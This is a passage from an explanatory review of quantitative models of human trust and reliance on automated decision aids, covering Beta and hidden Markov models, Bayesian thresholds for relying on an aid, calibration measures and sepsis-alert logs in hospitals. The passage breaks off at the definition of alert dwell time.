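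Suppose the pump has a fault of size 4 for one trial and the plant's performance drops by 20 points. Trust falls by 4.2 points, 2.96 from the fault and 1.24 from the lost performance. If everything works on the following trials, trust is about 0.9 points below its old level after the first, 0.5 after the second and 0.3 after the third. This fits Lee's summary in his doctoral thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), that the effects of faults on trust spread over several trials.

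Carrying over 57% of previous trust corresponds to a λ of 0.43 in the adjustment rule, which gives a half-life of about 1.2 trials. This is much shorter than seven cases, but the two half-lives are comparable only if a trial and a case mean much the same thing. A trial in this experiment was a period of running a plant, and participants completed only about 20 a day, so one trial probably gave them far more evidence about the pump than one alert gives a physician about a sepsis system.

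The equation includes terms from only one trial back. Raeth and Reising report Moray's explanation that adding earlier trials did not improve the fit. A fault three trials ago still affects current trust, because it lowered the trust rating at the time and each rating partly carries over into the next.

The equation also does not cap trust at 10, the top of the scale. If the plant performed perfectly and nothing failed, predicted trust would settle at 11.4. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues object that the model does not explain why trust should be a weighted sum of these quantities, and that it applies only where researchers can supply measures of performance and faults like those in the original experiment.

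Raeth and Reising's use of the equation shows the risk of applying it in a new setting. To predict fighter pilots' trust in automated decision aids, they added the danger of the mission and a longer memory, which faded gradually for experienced pilots and abruptly for inexperienced ones. In a simulated mission with seven failures, the inexperienced pilot's trust fell further but returned to 90% about 17 minutes sooner. None of these figures came from real pilots, and the difference follows from the memories that Raeth and Reising assumed. They acknowledged that experimental data did not support part of their extension.

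Lee and Moray's equation describes ratings of trust but not decisions to use the automation, which Lee modelled in a later experiment with the same kind of plant. This time-series model combined trust, self-confidence and each operator's general bias for or against automation, and accounted for 61% to 87% of the variation in use of the three automatic controllers.

### The Beta model

With a constant λ, an operator reacts to a mistake on her thousandth case just as strongly as she would have on her tenth, if her trust was the same both times. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, proposed a model in which trust settles down with experience. It has two running totals, α for successes and β for failures, and predicts trust as

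trust = α / (α + β).

Each success adds a fixed weight wₛ to α, and each failure adds a fixed weight w_f to β. Together, α and β define a Beta distribution, a curve showing how plausible each level of trust between 0 and 1 is. Its mean is α/(α + β), and the curve narrows as α and β grow.

In this invented example, an operator starts with totals of 4 and 2 and weights each success by 1 and each failure by 3.

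| | α | β | Mean trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 2 | 0.67 |
| After six successes | 10 | 2 | 0.83 |
| After one failure | 10 | 5 | 0.67 |
| After 15 more successes | 25 | 5 | 0.83 |

One failure cancels the effect of six successes, and the operator then needs 15 more successes to return to her previous peak. Her mean trust is 0.67 both at the start and after the failure, but after the failure a new outcome would change it less. At the start, a success would raise it by 0.05 and a failure would lower it by 0.22. After the failure, the changes would be 0.02 and 0.11.

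We can rewrite the model as the adjustment rule with a λ that shrinks. For a success,

λ = wₛ / (α + β + wₛ),

which is 1/7 at the start and 1/16 after the failure. The operator therefore has no single half-life. The number of successes in a row that would halve the distance between her trust and 1 is (α + β)/wₛ, which is 6 at the start and 15 after the failure. A researcher who reports a half-life from this model has to say how much experience the operator had at that point.

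The weights also determine where trust ends up. If the aid is right with probability r, trust eventually settles at

r × wₛ / (r × wₛ + (1 − r) × w_f).

If an aid is right 90% of the time, an operator who gives successes a weight of 1 and failures a weight of 3 would settle at a trust level of 0.75. An operator who weighted them equally, as the usual Bayesian calculation does, would settle at 0.90. The first operator's trust would stop changing while it was still too low, so a plateau does not prove that trust is well calibrated.

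Guo and Yang tested the model on existing data from 39 people. Each person flew four simulated drones while checking the drones' pictures for threats, helped by automated alerts that were right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials, over about an hour. To predict one person's ratings, the researchers estimated which starting totals and weights were common among the other 38 people, then adjusted these to fit the person's first ten ratings and one in every ten after that.

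For most participants, failures had a larger weight than successes. Starting values of α were also higher on average than those of β, so participants generally began with a favourable view of the drones. The model's predictions were typically off by 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for a model of Lee and Moray's type and 0.139 for Optimo, a model that infers trust from a robot's performance and the user's interventions.

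The comparison is somewhat biased towards the Beta model because Guo and Yang changed the other two so that all three used only the drones' record of successes and failures. This removed the information about interventions that Optimo normally uses. The Beta model's accuracy also depended on regular reports of trust. Its error was 0.059 when participants rated their trust every two trials and 0.085 when they did so every 25. Most people's trust levelled off after the early trials, so repeating each person's last rating might have worked quite well too, but Guo and Yang did not include that forecast in their comparison.

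They also sorted participants into three types. The trust of "Bayesian decision makers" responded to the drones' performance and then stabilised, as the model assumes. The trust of "oscillators" swung widely throughout. "Disbelievers" reported low trust throughout, including four people whose ratings were almost always very low. The sorting used only two measures, average trust and how badly the model predicted each person, so the labels "Bayesian decision maker" and "oscillator" partly describe how well the model fits someone. Neither a half-life nor a plateau means much for an oscillator, and a disbeliever in a study of reliance would probably be a censored observation.

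The model assumes that the aid's ability stays constant and that the operator learns immediately whether each case succeeded. A software update would break the first assumption. An operator with years of experience would have such large totals that the model would predict almost no response to the update, but a real operator might notice the change within a week.

### Hidden states of trust

Both Lee and Moray's equation and the Beta model rely on people rating their trust. A hospital's records usually contain only what clinicians did. Li, Lu and Yin (2023), in *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, infer trust from such choices with a hidden Markov model. At any moment the operator is in one of a few states that nobody can see. Each state gives her a different chance of accepting a recommendation, and between cases she may stay in the same state or move to another.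 The model has three parts:

- P(first state | the person's characteristics, the first task)
- P(next state | current state, next task, feedback on the last case)
- P(accept | current state, current task, feedback on the last case)

An operator's trust can be inferred from her choices. Suppose she accepts 50% of recommendations when her trust is low and 95% when it is high, and at first we think both states equally likely. If she accepts one recommendation, the probability that she is in the high state rises to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.50), or 66%. Three acceptances in a row would raise it to 87%, assuming she did not change state in the meantime. A single rejection at the start is much more informative than a single acceptance, because it lowers the probability from 50% to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.50), or 9%.

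Li and colleagues fitted the model to 245 people recruited through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant saw 20 profiles and judged whether the person described earned more than $50,000 a year. Each profile came with an AI model's prediction, which was right for 15 of the 20. Participants earned 10 points for a right answer and lost either 5 or 20 points for a wrong one, depending on their group. They learned after every case whether they had been right.

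A hidden Markov model with three states fitted best. The researchers labelled the states low, medium and high trust according to how often people in each one accepted the AI model's predictions. They compared the hidden Markov model's forecasts with those of several other models, including three general machine-learning methods, a model in which people weigh the benefits and drawbacks of accepting, and a more elaborate version of the adjustment rule. The hidden Markov model predicted individual choices best. The adjustment rule sometimes matched it in predicting the share of the group that accepted the AI's prediction at each step, but did significantly worse for individuals.

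In the fitted model, people were between 1.6 and 4.3 percentage points more likely to stay in the same state from one case to the next when mistakes had more serious consequences. Higher stakes seem to have made trust slightly slower to rise or fall.

Feedback had larger effects. People in the high state who had just accepted a prediction were 15 percentage points more likely to stay there if it was correct than if it was wrong. A correct prediction made people more likely to move to a higher state only when they had rejected it, perhaps because people learn more about an aid from discovering that it was right and they were wrong. Similarly, Yang and colleagues found that a correct recommendation raised trust ratings more if the participant's own first choice had been wrong.

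People in the low state who accepted a prediction were 19 percentage points more likely to stay in that state if the prediction was right than if it was wrong. This is harder to explain, because accepting good advice should not keep anyone's trust low. The published differences have no margins of error, so this may be noise, but it may also mean that the hidden states capture something besides trust.

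There is reason to suspect the latter, because participants saw the AI model's prediction together with the profile and never gave a first answer of their own. Li and colleagues therefore measured only agreement, which they call reliance. Their model could place someone who ignored the predictions in the high state if she was good at the task. It includes the details of each profile, which may reduce this problem by picking out the easy cases. The researchers did not ask participants how much they trusted the AI model, so they could not check the labels against ratings.

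Hidden states offer another way to date the start of reliance. The researcher calculates each operator's most likely sequence of states and notes the first case at which the operator enters the high-reliance state. This replaces an arbitrary rule, such as three switches in a row, with an estimate that uses every choice. The estimate would be more convincing with records of whether operators switched after initially disagreeing with the recommendation.

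### Choosing between the models

| Model | Data needed | Evidence of fit | What the fitted values mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustment rule | Repeated measures of trust or reliance, and the performance the operator saw | An elaborate version sometimes matched a group's acceptance curve but predicted individuals less well | Starting trust and one constant rate |
| Lee and Moray's equation | Trust ratings, fault sizes and performance on every trial | Error of 0.101 in the drone task, in modified form | How much trust carries over, and the separate effects of faults and performance |
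| Beta model | Success or failure on every case, some trust ratings, and ratings from earlier users | Error of 0.072 in the drone task | Starting trust, and weights for success and failure, with a rate that falls over time |
| Hidden Markov model | Choices, feedback and task details from many people, but no ratings | Best of the models compared at predicting individual choices in the income task | Chances of moving between states that the researcher has to name |

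The evidence in the third column is not enough to rank all four models, because the errors in the drone task concern trust ratings, while the scores in the income task concern decisions to accept or reject. A model can predict a person's decisions even if she does not rate her trust accurately. A researcher with a short record for each operator might start with the adjustment rule, because it has only two unknown values. The Beta model is more realistic when there is a rating after every case. The hidden Markov model suits a log that contains only decisions, provided there are enough operators to estimate its many transitions.

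All of these models must also accurately reflect what operators knew about the system's performance. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, some students got no feedback. A model that updated their trust using the adviser's true record would wrongly predict that their reliance on good and bad advisers would diverge. Li and colleagues warn that their model may not work where people get no immediate feedback.

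### Average curves and individual operators

Liu, Akash and colleagues (2021) found in *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* that fitting one curve to everyone can hide large differences between people. They showed participants recordings of a simulated car driving itself through ten junctions. Participants rated their trust after each junction and could press a key to show that they wanted to take over. At some junctions the car braked hard and late. The analysis covered 138 people who had experienced this braking before the end of the drive.

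Their trust rose gradually while the car drove well, dropped steeply after the first late braking, and then recovered more slowly than it had first risen. The adjustment rule with a constant λ cannot easily reproduce that slow recovery, because it predicts that trust rises faster when the gap is larger. The Beta model does reproduce it, as in the earlier example, where the operator needed 6 successes to reach 0.83 the first time and 15 the second. A single half-life for the whole drive would be too long for the initial rise and too short for the recovery.

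Individuals varied widely around these averages, so Liu and colleagues grouped participants with similar patterns. The 102 "confident" participants started with more trust than the 36 "skeptical" ones, lost it more slowly after late braking and had higher trust during the recovery. Fitting a separate model to each group reduced the average squared error in predicted trust by about 30% compared with one model for everyone. Grouping people by age, gender or driving style helped much less.

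Part of this improvement came from assigning people to groups using ratings from the whole drive, including those that the models then had to predict. A system in use would have to assign a new user after only a few ratings, and would sometimes choose the wrong group. The participants were also watching a car, not receiving advice, so the proportions of confident and skeptical people may be quite different among clinicians or investors.

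Averages can also make sudden changes look gradual, as in the earlier example of five operators who each stopped all at once, and even a perfect fit to the group does not rule this out. Return to operator B, who started at 0.2 and moved towards 0.95 with a λ of 0.1, and suppose now that these figures are her chance of following a recommendation. Her curve after n cases is

0.95 − 0.75 × 0.9ⁿ.

A large group of people who change suddenly can produce the same average curve as gradual change. Suppose each person follows 20% of recommendations at first and, at every case, has a 10% chance of switching permanently to following 95%. After n cases, a share 0.9ⁿ of the group has not yet switched, so the group's average reliance is also 0.95 − 0.75 × 0.9ⁿ, though nobody ever follows half the recommendations. The apparent half-life of seven cases comes from the 10% chance of switching at each case,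 known as the hazard rate.

This may be why the adjustment rule in the income experiment could match the group but not the individuals, although the two models also differed in other ways. A researcher can tell gradual from sudden change only by looking at each person's sequence of decisions. Operators who change gradually should go through a period of accepting some recommendations and rejecting others, while those who change suddenly should go almost directly from rejecting most to accepting nearly all.

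Fitting a separate model to each person avoids averaging across people, but few people supply enough data. Guo and Yang offer a sensible compromise, which starts from other users' values and adjusts them for each person. The method's typical error was 0.076 with ratings from a person's first five trials and only slightly lower, 0.068, with ratings from the first 40. Both figures also required a further rating every ten trials, which few hospitals or banks would ask their staff to provide.

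## Comparing the speed of reliance with the evidence for it

A fitted rate of change shows how quickly an operator's trust or reliance changed. To judge whether that speed was appropriate, a researcher also needs to know how reliable the aid is, how accurate the operator is without it, how serious each kind of mistake is, and what the operator knew about the aid at the time.

Whether an aid helps depends partly on the operator's own accuracy, which is easy to overlook. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites earlier work suggesting that aids may do more harm than good when their reliability is below about 70–75%. This threshold is a useful warning for designers, but it can't hold for every operator. Someone who is right 60% of the time may gain by following an aid that is 70% accurate, while someone who is right 95% of the time would usually lose by deferring to one that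 is 90% accurate.

Judging reliance in hindsight can also be misleading. Suppose an operator follows an untested aid from her first case, and it later proves to be right 95% of the time. She was lucky, and the same habit would have led her to make more errors with a less accurate aid.

### How many successes justify reliance

Bayesian statistics offers a standard for how far each success or failure should change an operator's opinion of an aid. It combines her initial estimate with the record she has seen:

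expected accuracy = (S × p + successes) / (S + successes + failures).

Here p is her estimate of the aid's accuracy before she sees it work, and S is the weight of that estimate, counted in cases. If S is 10, the estimate counts as much as ten cases. The calculation is the same as in the Beta model with equal weights for success and failure, but it now gives what she ought to believe.

Suppose an operator is right 80% of the time and regards all errors as equally bad. Each case has two possible answers, and her errors are independent of the aid's. When she and the aid disagree, she should follow whichever is more accurate overall, so she has reason to rely on the aid once its expected accuracy reaches 80%. She starts with no idea how accurate the aid is and sets p at 0.5.

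If S is 2, three successes in a row are enough, because (1 + 3)/(2 + 3) = 0.8. If S is 10, she needs 15, because (5 + 15)/(10 + 15) = 0.8. If p is already 0.8, she can rely on the aid immediately, provided that the estimate has a sound basis, such as a test on thousands of similar patients rather than a colleague's enthusiasm for a different product.

An aid that is right 90% of the time has only a 21% chance of getting 15 cases right in a row. Each failure means that the operator needs four more successes, since an accuracy of 80% is four successes for every failure. With S at 10, a record of 27 successes and three failures is just enough to reach 80%: (5 + 27)/(10 + 30) = 0.8.

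We can now judge the physician who began treating patients in response to most sepsis alerts from about the thirtieth alert. Suppose S is 10 for her, as in this example, and she soon learned whether each alert was right. If three of the first thirty alerts were wrong, she began to rely on the system just when the evidence justified it. If all thirty were right, she began 15 alerts late.

The result depends heavily on S, which nobody can observe directly. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, estimated it by asking people two hypothetical questions: how accurate would you think the AI system was if its next answer were right, and how accurate if it were wrong? The further apart the two replies, the less weight the person gives her initial estimate:

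S = 1/(reply if right − reply if wrong) − 1.

Someone with an S of 2 who starts at 50% would move to 67% after a right answer and to 33% after a wrong one. With an S of 10, they would move only to about 55% or 45%.

This method tests whether people are consistent with their own starting point, which may be unreasonable. An operator who begins with p at 0.2 and S at 100 would need 300 successes in a row before her estimate of the aid's accuracy reached 80%. She could follow the formula exactly and still reject an excellent aid for months. A researcher who calls operators slow should therefore say whether the comparison uses their own initial estimates or the estimate the available evidence supported.

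### When one mistake costs more than another

Suppose now that missing a case of sepsis is three times as costly as treating a patient who doesn't have it. The physician should treat whenever the odds of sepsis are at least 1 to 3. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that half of her patients have sepsis, and that she and the aid are each as accurate with septic patients as with others. If the aid, with accuracy a, flags sepsis and she doubts it, the odds of sepsis are

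a/(1 − a) × 0.2/0.8.

The last fraction comes from her own accuracy of 80%. If she suspects sepsis and the aid indicates none, the same expression gives the odds against sepsis, which must be at least 3 to 1 before she holds off on treatment.

| Situation | Accuracy the aid needs | Successes in a row if S = 2 | Successes in a row if S = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both mistakes cost the same | 80% | 3 | 15 |
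| Missing sepsis costs three times as much; the aid flags it and she doubts it | 57% | 1 | 2 |
| Missing sepsis costs three times as much; she suspects it and the aid does not | 92% | 11 | 55 |

She should therefore start acting on alarms almost at once but take much longer to let the aid's silence reassure her. Reporting a single time to reliance for both responses would hide this difference. Following an alert on her third case may not mean she is gullible, because the harm from missing sepsis justifies it.

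### Demanding 95% confidence

The Bayesian standard identifies the point at which the aid becomes the better bet. Before letting staff stop checking an aid's answers, a hospital may want stronger evidence, such as 95% confidence that the error rate is below some limit. An aid that is wrong 10% of the time has a 0.9ⁿ chance of getting n cases right in a row. This chance first falls below 5% at n = 29, so ruling out an error rate of 10% or more takes 29 error-free cases. Ruling out a rate of 1% or more takes 299. On a ward with two cases a day, that is about two weeks for the 10% limit and five months for the 1% limit. If the aid makes one error, the requirement for the 10% limit rises from 29 cases to 46.

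Most of the extra waiting comes from the lower error rate rather than from the demand for confidence. The operator in the example is wrong 20% of the time, so she needs only 14 error-free cases to be 95% confident that the aid makes fewer errors than she does. That is about the same number as under the Bayesian standard with S at 10.

The two standards suit different decisions. An operator who disagrees with an aid has to choose an answer now, and she would get more answers wrong if she refused the answer more likely to be right until she had seen 29 successes. A hospital that is about to remove a safety check can usually wait.

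### How far people's beliefs move

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju compared people's changes of belief with the Bayesian standard. They gave 240 people in the United States three tasks, with ten trials of each. A simulated AI assistant was right 30% of the time when spotting grammatical errors, 60% when planning a day's travel and 90% when answering questions about pictures. On each trial, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the assistant answer. They then saw the correct answer and rated the assistant's chance of being right next time from 0 to 100. On average, their ratings moved in the right direction but only about half as far as the standard required.

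That average could produce very different times to reliance. Suppose our operator's belief always moved exactly half as far as it should. An endless run of successes would move the Bayesian estimate from 50% towards 100%, but hers only towards 75%. She would never reach 80%, the point at which she would think the aid as accurate as herself. Suppose instead that half of a group update fully and the other half never change their minds. The group still moves half as far as it should on average, but the first half are ready to rely on the aid after 15 successes, while the others' times to reliance are censored.

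In August 2026 the same researchers published a reanalysis, *The Belief Update Gate*, which found that 67.3% of ratings did not change after feedback. They measured responsiveness as a slope, where 1 means that ratings moved as far as the Bayesian standard and 0 means that they did not respond. The slope was 0.494 overall and 0.949 among ratings that moved.

The researchers selected the second group of ratings because those ratings had changed, so they warn against concluding that people update almost perfectly whenever they update at all. They also warn that an unchanged rating does not prove that the participant's belief stayed the same. Participants may have rounded their answers, ignored changes that seemed too small to report, or become tired of the question.

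Rounding alone can produce both effects. Suppose a participant's belief rises steadily from 60 to 63, 66 and then 69, and she reports it to the nearest ten. Her ratings are 60, 60, 70 and 70. Two of the three changes are zero, which makes her look stubborn. The other is ten points, which makes her look excitable, although her belief moved by only three.

The standard was also uncertain. The researchers could use replies to the hypothetical questions to estimate S for only 440 of the 720 sets of ten trials. For another 216, they assumed an S of 10.

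Still, some participants probably did fail to learn. Those whose ratings never changed during the 30 trials misjudged the assistant's accuracy by an average of 30 percentage points at both the start and the end of a task. Among everyone else, the average error fell from 31 points to 21. Both groups saw equally surprising outcomes, so they had equal reason to change their ratings.

A participant's choices can help show whether her belief has stayed the same or only her reported rating has. If she keeps reporting 50% but starts handing the assistant questions that she used to answer herself, her belief has probably changed. If neither her rating nor her choices change, it is more likely that she has not learned.

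### Scoring right and wrong advice separately

Beliefs show whether an operator has the right opinion of an aid. Whether she relies on it well also depends on which recommendations she follows, so researchers score her responses to right and wrong advice separately. Campagner and colleagues describe a pair of measures that do this using the operator's initial answer:

- **Relative AI reliance** covers cases where she was wrong at first and the aid was right. It is the share in which she changed to the right answer.
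- **Relative self-reliance** covers cases where she was right at first and the aid was wrong. It is the share in which she kept her answer.

In the earlier example, the operator is right 80% of the time and the aid 90% of the time, with independent errors and two possible answers. They disagree on 26 of 100 cases. The aid is right in 18 of these and the operator in eight. The table shows three ways of handling these disagreements.

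| Operator | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Switch rate | Final decisions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 18 of 18 | 0 of 8 | 69% | 98 |
| Indiscriminate | 12 of 18 | 6 of 8 | 69% | 86 |
| Cautious | 13 of 18 | 0 of 8 | 50% | 93 |

The ideal and indiscriminate operators switch equally often, so a reliance curve would not show the difference between them. But the indiscriminate operator gets 12 more cases wrong than the ideal operator. She would do better if she followed the aid every time, with 90 right decisions. The cautious operator relies on the aid less than she should but still does better than the indiscriminate operator or the aid alone.

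If the aid is right in 69% of disagreements, a switch rate of 69% is ideal only for someone who can tell which recommendations to follow. If nothing on the screen or at the bedside helps them tell good advice from bad, they should switch in every disagreement, because the aid is more likely to be right each time. Switching in only 69% of disagreements would then lead to more errors than always switching.

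Sometimes an operator has good reason to follow an aid in particular cases but not in general. In one experiment in *Adjust for Trust*, doctors diagnosed imaginary patients with a simulated AI assistant. The doctors were right 74% of the time on their own and the assistant 71%, so even a very long record would not have justified deferring to it every time. But the assistant gave its confidence in each diagnosis, between 50% and 95%, and these figures were accurate. A doctor who was unsure of her own answer could gain by switching when the assistant was 95% confident.

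The doctors' general trust in the assistant seems to have affected whether they accepted individual diagnoses, both right and wrong. When they initially disagreed with a wrong diagnosis, they accepted it 26% of the time if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. When the diagnosis was right, they rejected it 68% of the time if their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

### Wrong beliefs, wrong rules and wrong cases

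*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* points out that an operator can reject good advice for two reasons. She may underestimate the chance that the aid is right, in which case showing her its test results may help. Or she may judge that chance correctly but apply a poor rule, such as following the aid only when she is certain. The researcher may also have misjudged her aims. If she has to justify every change of mind to a supervisor, for example, switching has a drawback for her that the experiment's scoring leaves out.

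To separate these causes, a researcher would need to ask operators how accurate they think the aid is, as Biswas and colleagues did. If an operator rates the aid at 90% and herself at 80% but still keeps her own answer, either her rule for deciding when to follow the aid is flawed or following it has a drawback that the researcher has missed.

Using decisions alone, the framework makes a different division. It compares the operator with an imaginary rational decision-maker who sees the same information and chooses between the operator's initial answer and the aid's. It then calculates four scores, which can include different costs for different errors:

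- R₀ is the better of always following the operator's initial answer and always following the aid.
- R is the rational decision-maker's score.
- Rᵐ is the rational decision-maker's score if she must follow the aid as often as the real operator does.
- B is the real operator's score.

The operator's shortfall then has two parts:

reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ)/(R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B)/(R − R₀).

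Reliance loss comes from following the aid too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. Suppose the information in our example was enough to show who was right in every disagreement. Then R is 98 and R₀ is 90. The indiscriminate operator has no reliance loss, because she follows the aid as often as she should, but her discrimination loss is (98 − 86)/8 = 1.5. The cautious operator has a reliance loss of (98 − 93)/8 = 0.625 and no discrimination loss.

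The researchers used this method to reanalyze an earlier experiment, in which Bansal and colleagues had asked people to answer questions from a law-school admission test with an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations did not improve the participants' results, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had led people to rely on the system too much. The researchers found that participants did rely on it somewhat too often, but nearly all of their shortfall came from following it on the wrong questions, so training them to trust it less would probably have made little difference.

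In another experiment, on detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI system was so much better than the participants that even a rational decision-maker gained little from also considering the participants' answers. A participant who knew the system's accuracy could reasonably have relied on it from the first review.

R is hard to estimate because every hotel review is different. The researchers therefore mostly assumed that the rational decision-maker already knows the outcome of each one, which sets the highest possible standard and can exaggerate how far people fall short. They report that a more conservative method, which groups similar cases, supported the same conclusions.

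Campagner and colleagues criticise the framework's definition of appropriate reliance for ignoring whether people reject wrong advice. The criticism is fair if a researcher reports only how often people should follow the aid. It is less convincing against the whole framework, because accepting wrong advice in place of right advice increases discrimination loss.

### Time to calibration

An operator may start to rely on an aid long before she learns which recommendations to follow. Her time to calibration is the number of cases she takes to learn this. Min Hun Lee (2026), in *From Accuracy to Readiness*, suggests estimating it with a rolling window, recalculating her scores over the most recent cases as each new one arrives. Trainers could stop training each person once her scores are good and stable. Lee does not say how long the window should be or what counts as good, so each study has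 to decide.

One of Lee's proposed scores is the reliance slope, the share of right recommendations that match the operator's final decision minus the share of wrong ones that do. It has a serious flaw as a measure of calibration, because it gives operators credit for their own skill. An operator who is right 80% of the time and never looks at the aid will match 80% of its right recommendations and 20% of its wrong ones, so her reliance slope is 0.6. Someone who follows every recommendation has a slope of zero. Calculating the scores only from cases where the operator initially disagreed with the aid avoids this problem.

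In this invented example, an operator works through 400 cases with the 90% aid. She counts as calibrated once she follows at least 80% of right advice and at most 25% of wrong advice in two consecutive blocks of 100 cases.

| Cases | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Switch rate | Final decisions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 12 of 18 | 6 of 8 | 69% | 86 |
| 101–200 | 13 of 18 | 5 of 8 | 69% | 88 |
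| 201–300 | 15 of 18 | 2 of 8 | 65% | 93 |
| 301–400 | 15 of 18 | 2 of 8 | 65% | 93 |

She went from accepting most wrong recommendations to rejecting most of them, but her switch rate hardly changed. Judged by switch rate alone, she would seem to have settled into a routine in the first block and learned nothing afterwards. She first met the standard in the third block and met it again in the fourth, so her time to calibration is 300 cases, counting to the end of the third block.

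The measure also needs a lot of data. In the example, each block contains only eight cases in which the operator was right and the aid was wrong, so one different decision would change her score by more than 12 percentage points. On a ward with two cases a day, each block would take 50 days. A more accurate aid makes fewer mistakes, so it takes longer to find out whether people can catch them.

Researchers can pool data from operators to estimate when a group becomes calibrated, though some people may never do so, which again may not be visible in the average. In training, researchers can also add deliberate errors. If 20 of the 60 recommendations in a session were wrong, the session would test an operator quickly, but she would also learn that the aid is right only two-thirds of the time. Trainers would need to tell her afterwards that the real aid is more accurate, and she might still behave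 differently on the ward.

### When the system changes

Like the Beta model, the Bayesian standard assumes that the aid's accuracy stays the same, but a software update can make most of the record irrelevant.

Suppose our operator, with p at 0.5 and S at 10, has seen the aid get 180 cases right and 20 wrong. Her estimate of its accuracy is 185/210, or 88%. An update then reduces its real accuracy to 60%. If she keeps counting every case equally, her estimate stays above 80% for about the next 85 cases, or six weeks at two a day. During that time she would be following the formula correctly but relying on an aid much less accurate than she is.

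She could instead keep the 88% as her new p but cut its weight back to ten cases when the update arrives. Her estimate would then fall below 80% after about five cases at the new accuracy. But she would also react more strongly to bad luck. Even if the update had changed nothing, two errors in the first two cases would stop her relying on a good aid.

People seem to give recent cases more weight. In *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024) reanalysed three experiments in which 240 students classified ships with an automated aid and estimated its reliability after every decision. In most groups the aid's reliability changed without warning. In one group, it alternated between 95% and 55% every 40 decisions. Students' estimates moved towards the true reliability but never fully caught up with it.

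The researchers tested which of several learning rules best described each student. A Bayesian rule that assumed fixed reliability was best for at most 9% of the clearly classified students in any group. The most successful rule overall ran a slow and a fast version of the adjustment rule side by side, and used the fast one only when the two estimates were far apart. In the group whose aid fell from 90% to 75% after 40 decisions and stayed there, the slow rate was 0.03 on average and the fast rate was 0.35. Used alone, these rates would give half-lives of about 23 cases and fewer than two cases. A person who learns this way may barely respond to an isolated error but change her opinion abruptly after several errors close together.

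Other researchers fitted a model in which people look for a point where the aid changed, then discard what they saw before it. An operator should do something similar after an update, but she has to notice the change first.

Small changes in an aid's reliability are easy to miss. In one experiment, reliability fell from 90% to 70%, 50% or 30%, depending on the group, for 40 decisions. Of the clearly classified students, 47% of those who experienced the smallest fall were best described as not learning at all, compared with 4% of those who experienced the largest. Yet even the smallest fall would make the aid less accurate than an operator who is right 80% of the time.

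Even with feedback, people may not notice that an aid's reliability has changed. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (2025), participants used an aid whose reliability changed between blocks of trials, and they received immediate feedback on how well they had done. The aid's initial reliability affected their trust, but their trust fell whether the aid was getting better or worse.

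People may also carry over opinions from largely unrelated situations. In Biswas and colleagues' experiment, participants who rated the assistant ten points higher than others did at the end of one task rated it three or four points higher at the start of the next. The researchers treat starting afresh as the rational choice. Some carry-over could be sensible when people know nothing else about a system, but in this experiment the assistant's accuracy on one task did not reliably indicate its accuracy on another. An operator may similarly assume that an updated alert is as good as the old one.

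Unlike the students in these experiments, an organisation usually knows when an update is due. It can tell staff what has changed and give them fresh test results as a sound basis for a new p. Lee also recommends retraining people on the new version's likely errors and testing their reliance again. Researchers therefore need to record the software version with every case and start a new count at each update. Otherwise, an operator who sensibly stops relying on a worse version will look as if she has lost trust in a good one.

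## Clinical decision support

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians alerts, reminders or recommendations about particular patients, usually inside the electronic health record. The record logs the time of most events, so a hospital can study responses to thousands of recommendations without running an experiment. But the time between an alert and the logged response includes much more than the clinician's decision, and the hospital seldom knows what the clinician would have done without the alert.

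### One alert from firing to treatment

The table follows an invented sepsis alert through a hospital's records.

| Event | Time | Since previous event | What the interval mostly reflects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert fires | 14:00:00 | | |
| Record displays it to a physician | 14:12:00 | 12 min | How soon someone opens the patient's record |
| She opens it | 14:12:20 | 20 s | Whether she notices it and thinks it worth opening |
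| She accepts it | 14:12:50 | 30 s | Reading and judging |
| She orders an antibiotic | 14:20:00 | 7 min 10 s | Further checks and finding the right order |
| A nurse gives the first dose | 15:05:00 | 45 min | Pharmacy, staffing and other patients' needs |

The physician's decision time, measured from when the alert appears, is 50 seconds, and the time to treatment is 65 minutes. If the nurse had twice as many patients, the time to treatment might rise to 90 minutes even though the physician decided just as quickly. If the hospital then hired more nurses, patients would be treated sooner, and a researcher who had only the first and last timestamps could mistake this for growing reliance on the alert. The timestamps can also show that a physician agreed with the alert without relying on it, as when she orders the antibiotic at 14:05, before she sees the alert.

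Clinicians do not always notice an alert when it appears. In *Interruptive Versus Noninterruptive Clinical Decision Support*, a usability study, seven of 12 clinicians did not quickly notice an alert that let them keep working, and someone had to point it out. Pop-ups avoid this problem because they block the screen and are already open when they appear.

Logs can also show what clinicians do after they open an alert. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* (Amroze et al., 2019) tracked 616 alerts that primary care physicians could choose to open. Physicians went straight to the patient's record after 55% of alerts that recommended a medication, but after only 28% of those that just gave information. When they did not go to the record, they typically kept the alert on screen for 15 seconds. The researchers also looked for related actions through the end of the following day,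 which would include a prescription changed hours after the physician closed the alert. Only 31 of the alerts recommended a medication, and physicians would have made some of the prescription changes anyway.

Linking response times to patients' outcomes is harder still. In 2022 Adams, Henry and others published a study of patient outcomes at several sites after hospitals introduced the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), the sepsis alert whose users Henry and colleagues interviewed. If patients whose alerts clinicians confirmed promptly did better than patients whose alerts waited for hours, that would be weak evidence that the alert helped, unless researchers could account for staffing and for how ill each patient was. A ward with enough staff to answer alerts promptly probably gives better care in other ways, and clinicians may confirm the most obvious cases first.

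### Dwell time

McDaniel, Burlison and colleagues (2015), in *Alert dwell time*, introduced a measure that hospitals can calculate from the logs they already keep:

dwell time = time the clinician dismisses the alert − time the system generates it.

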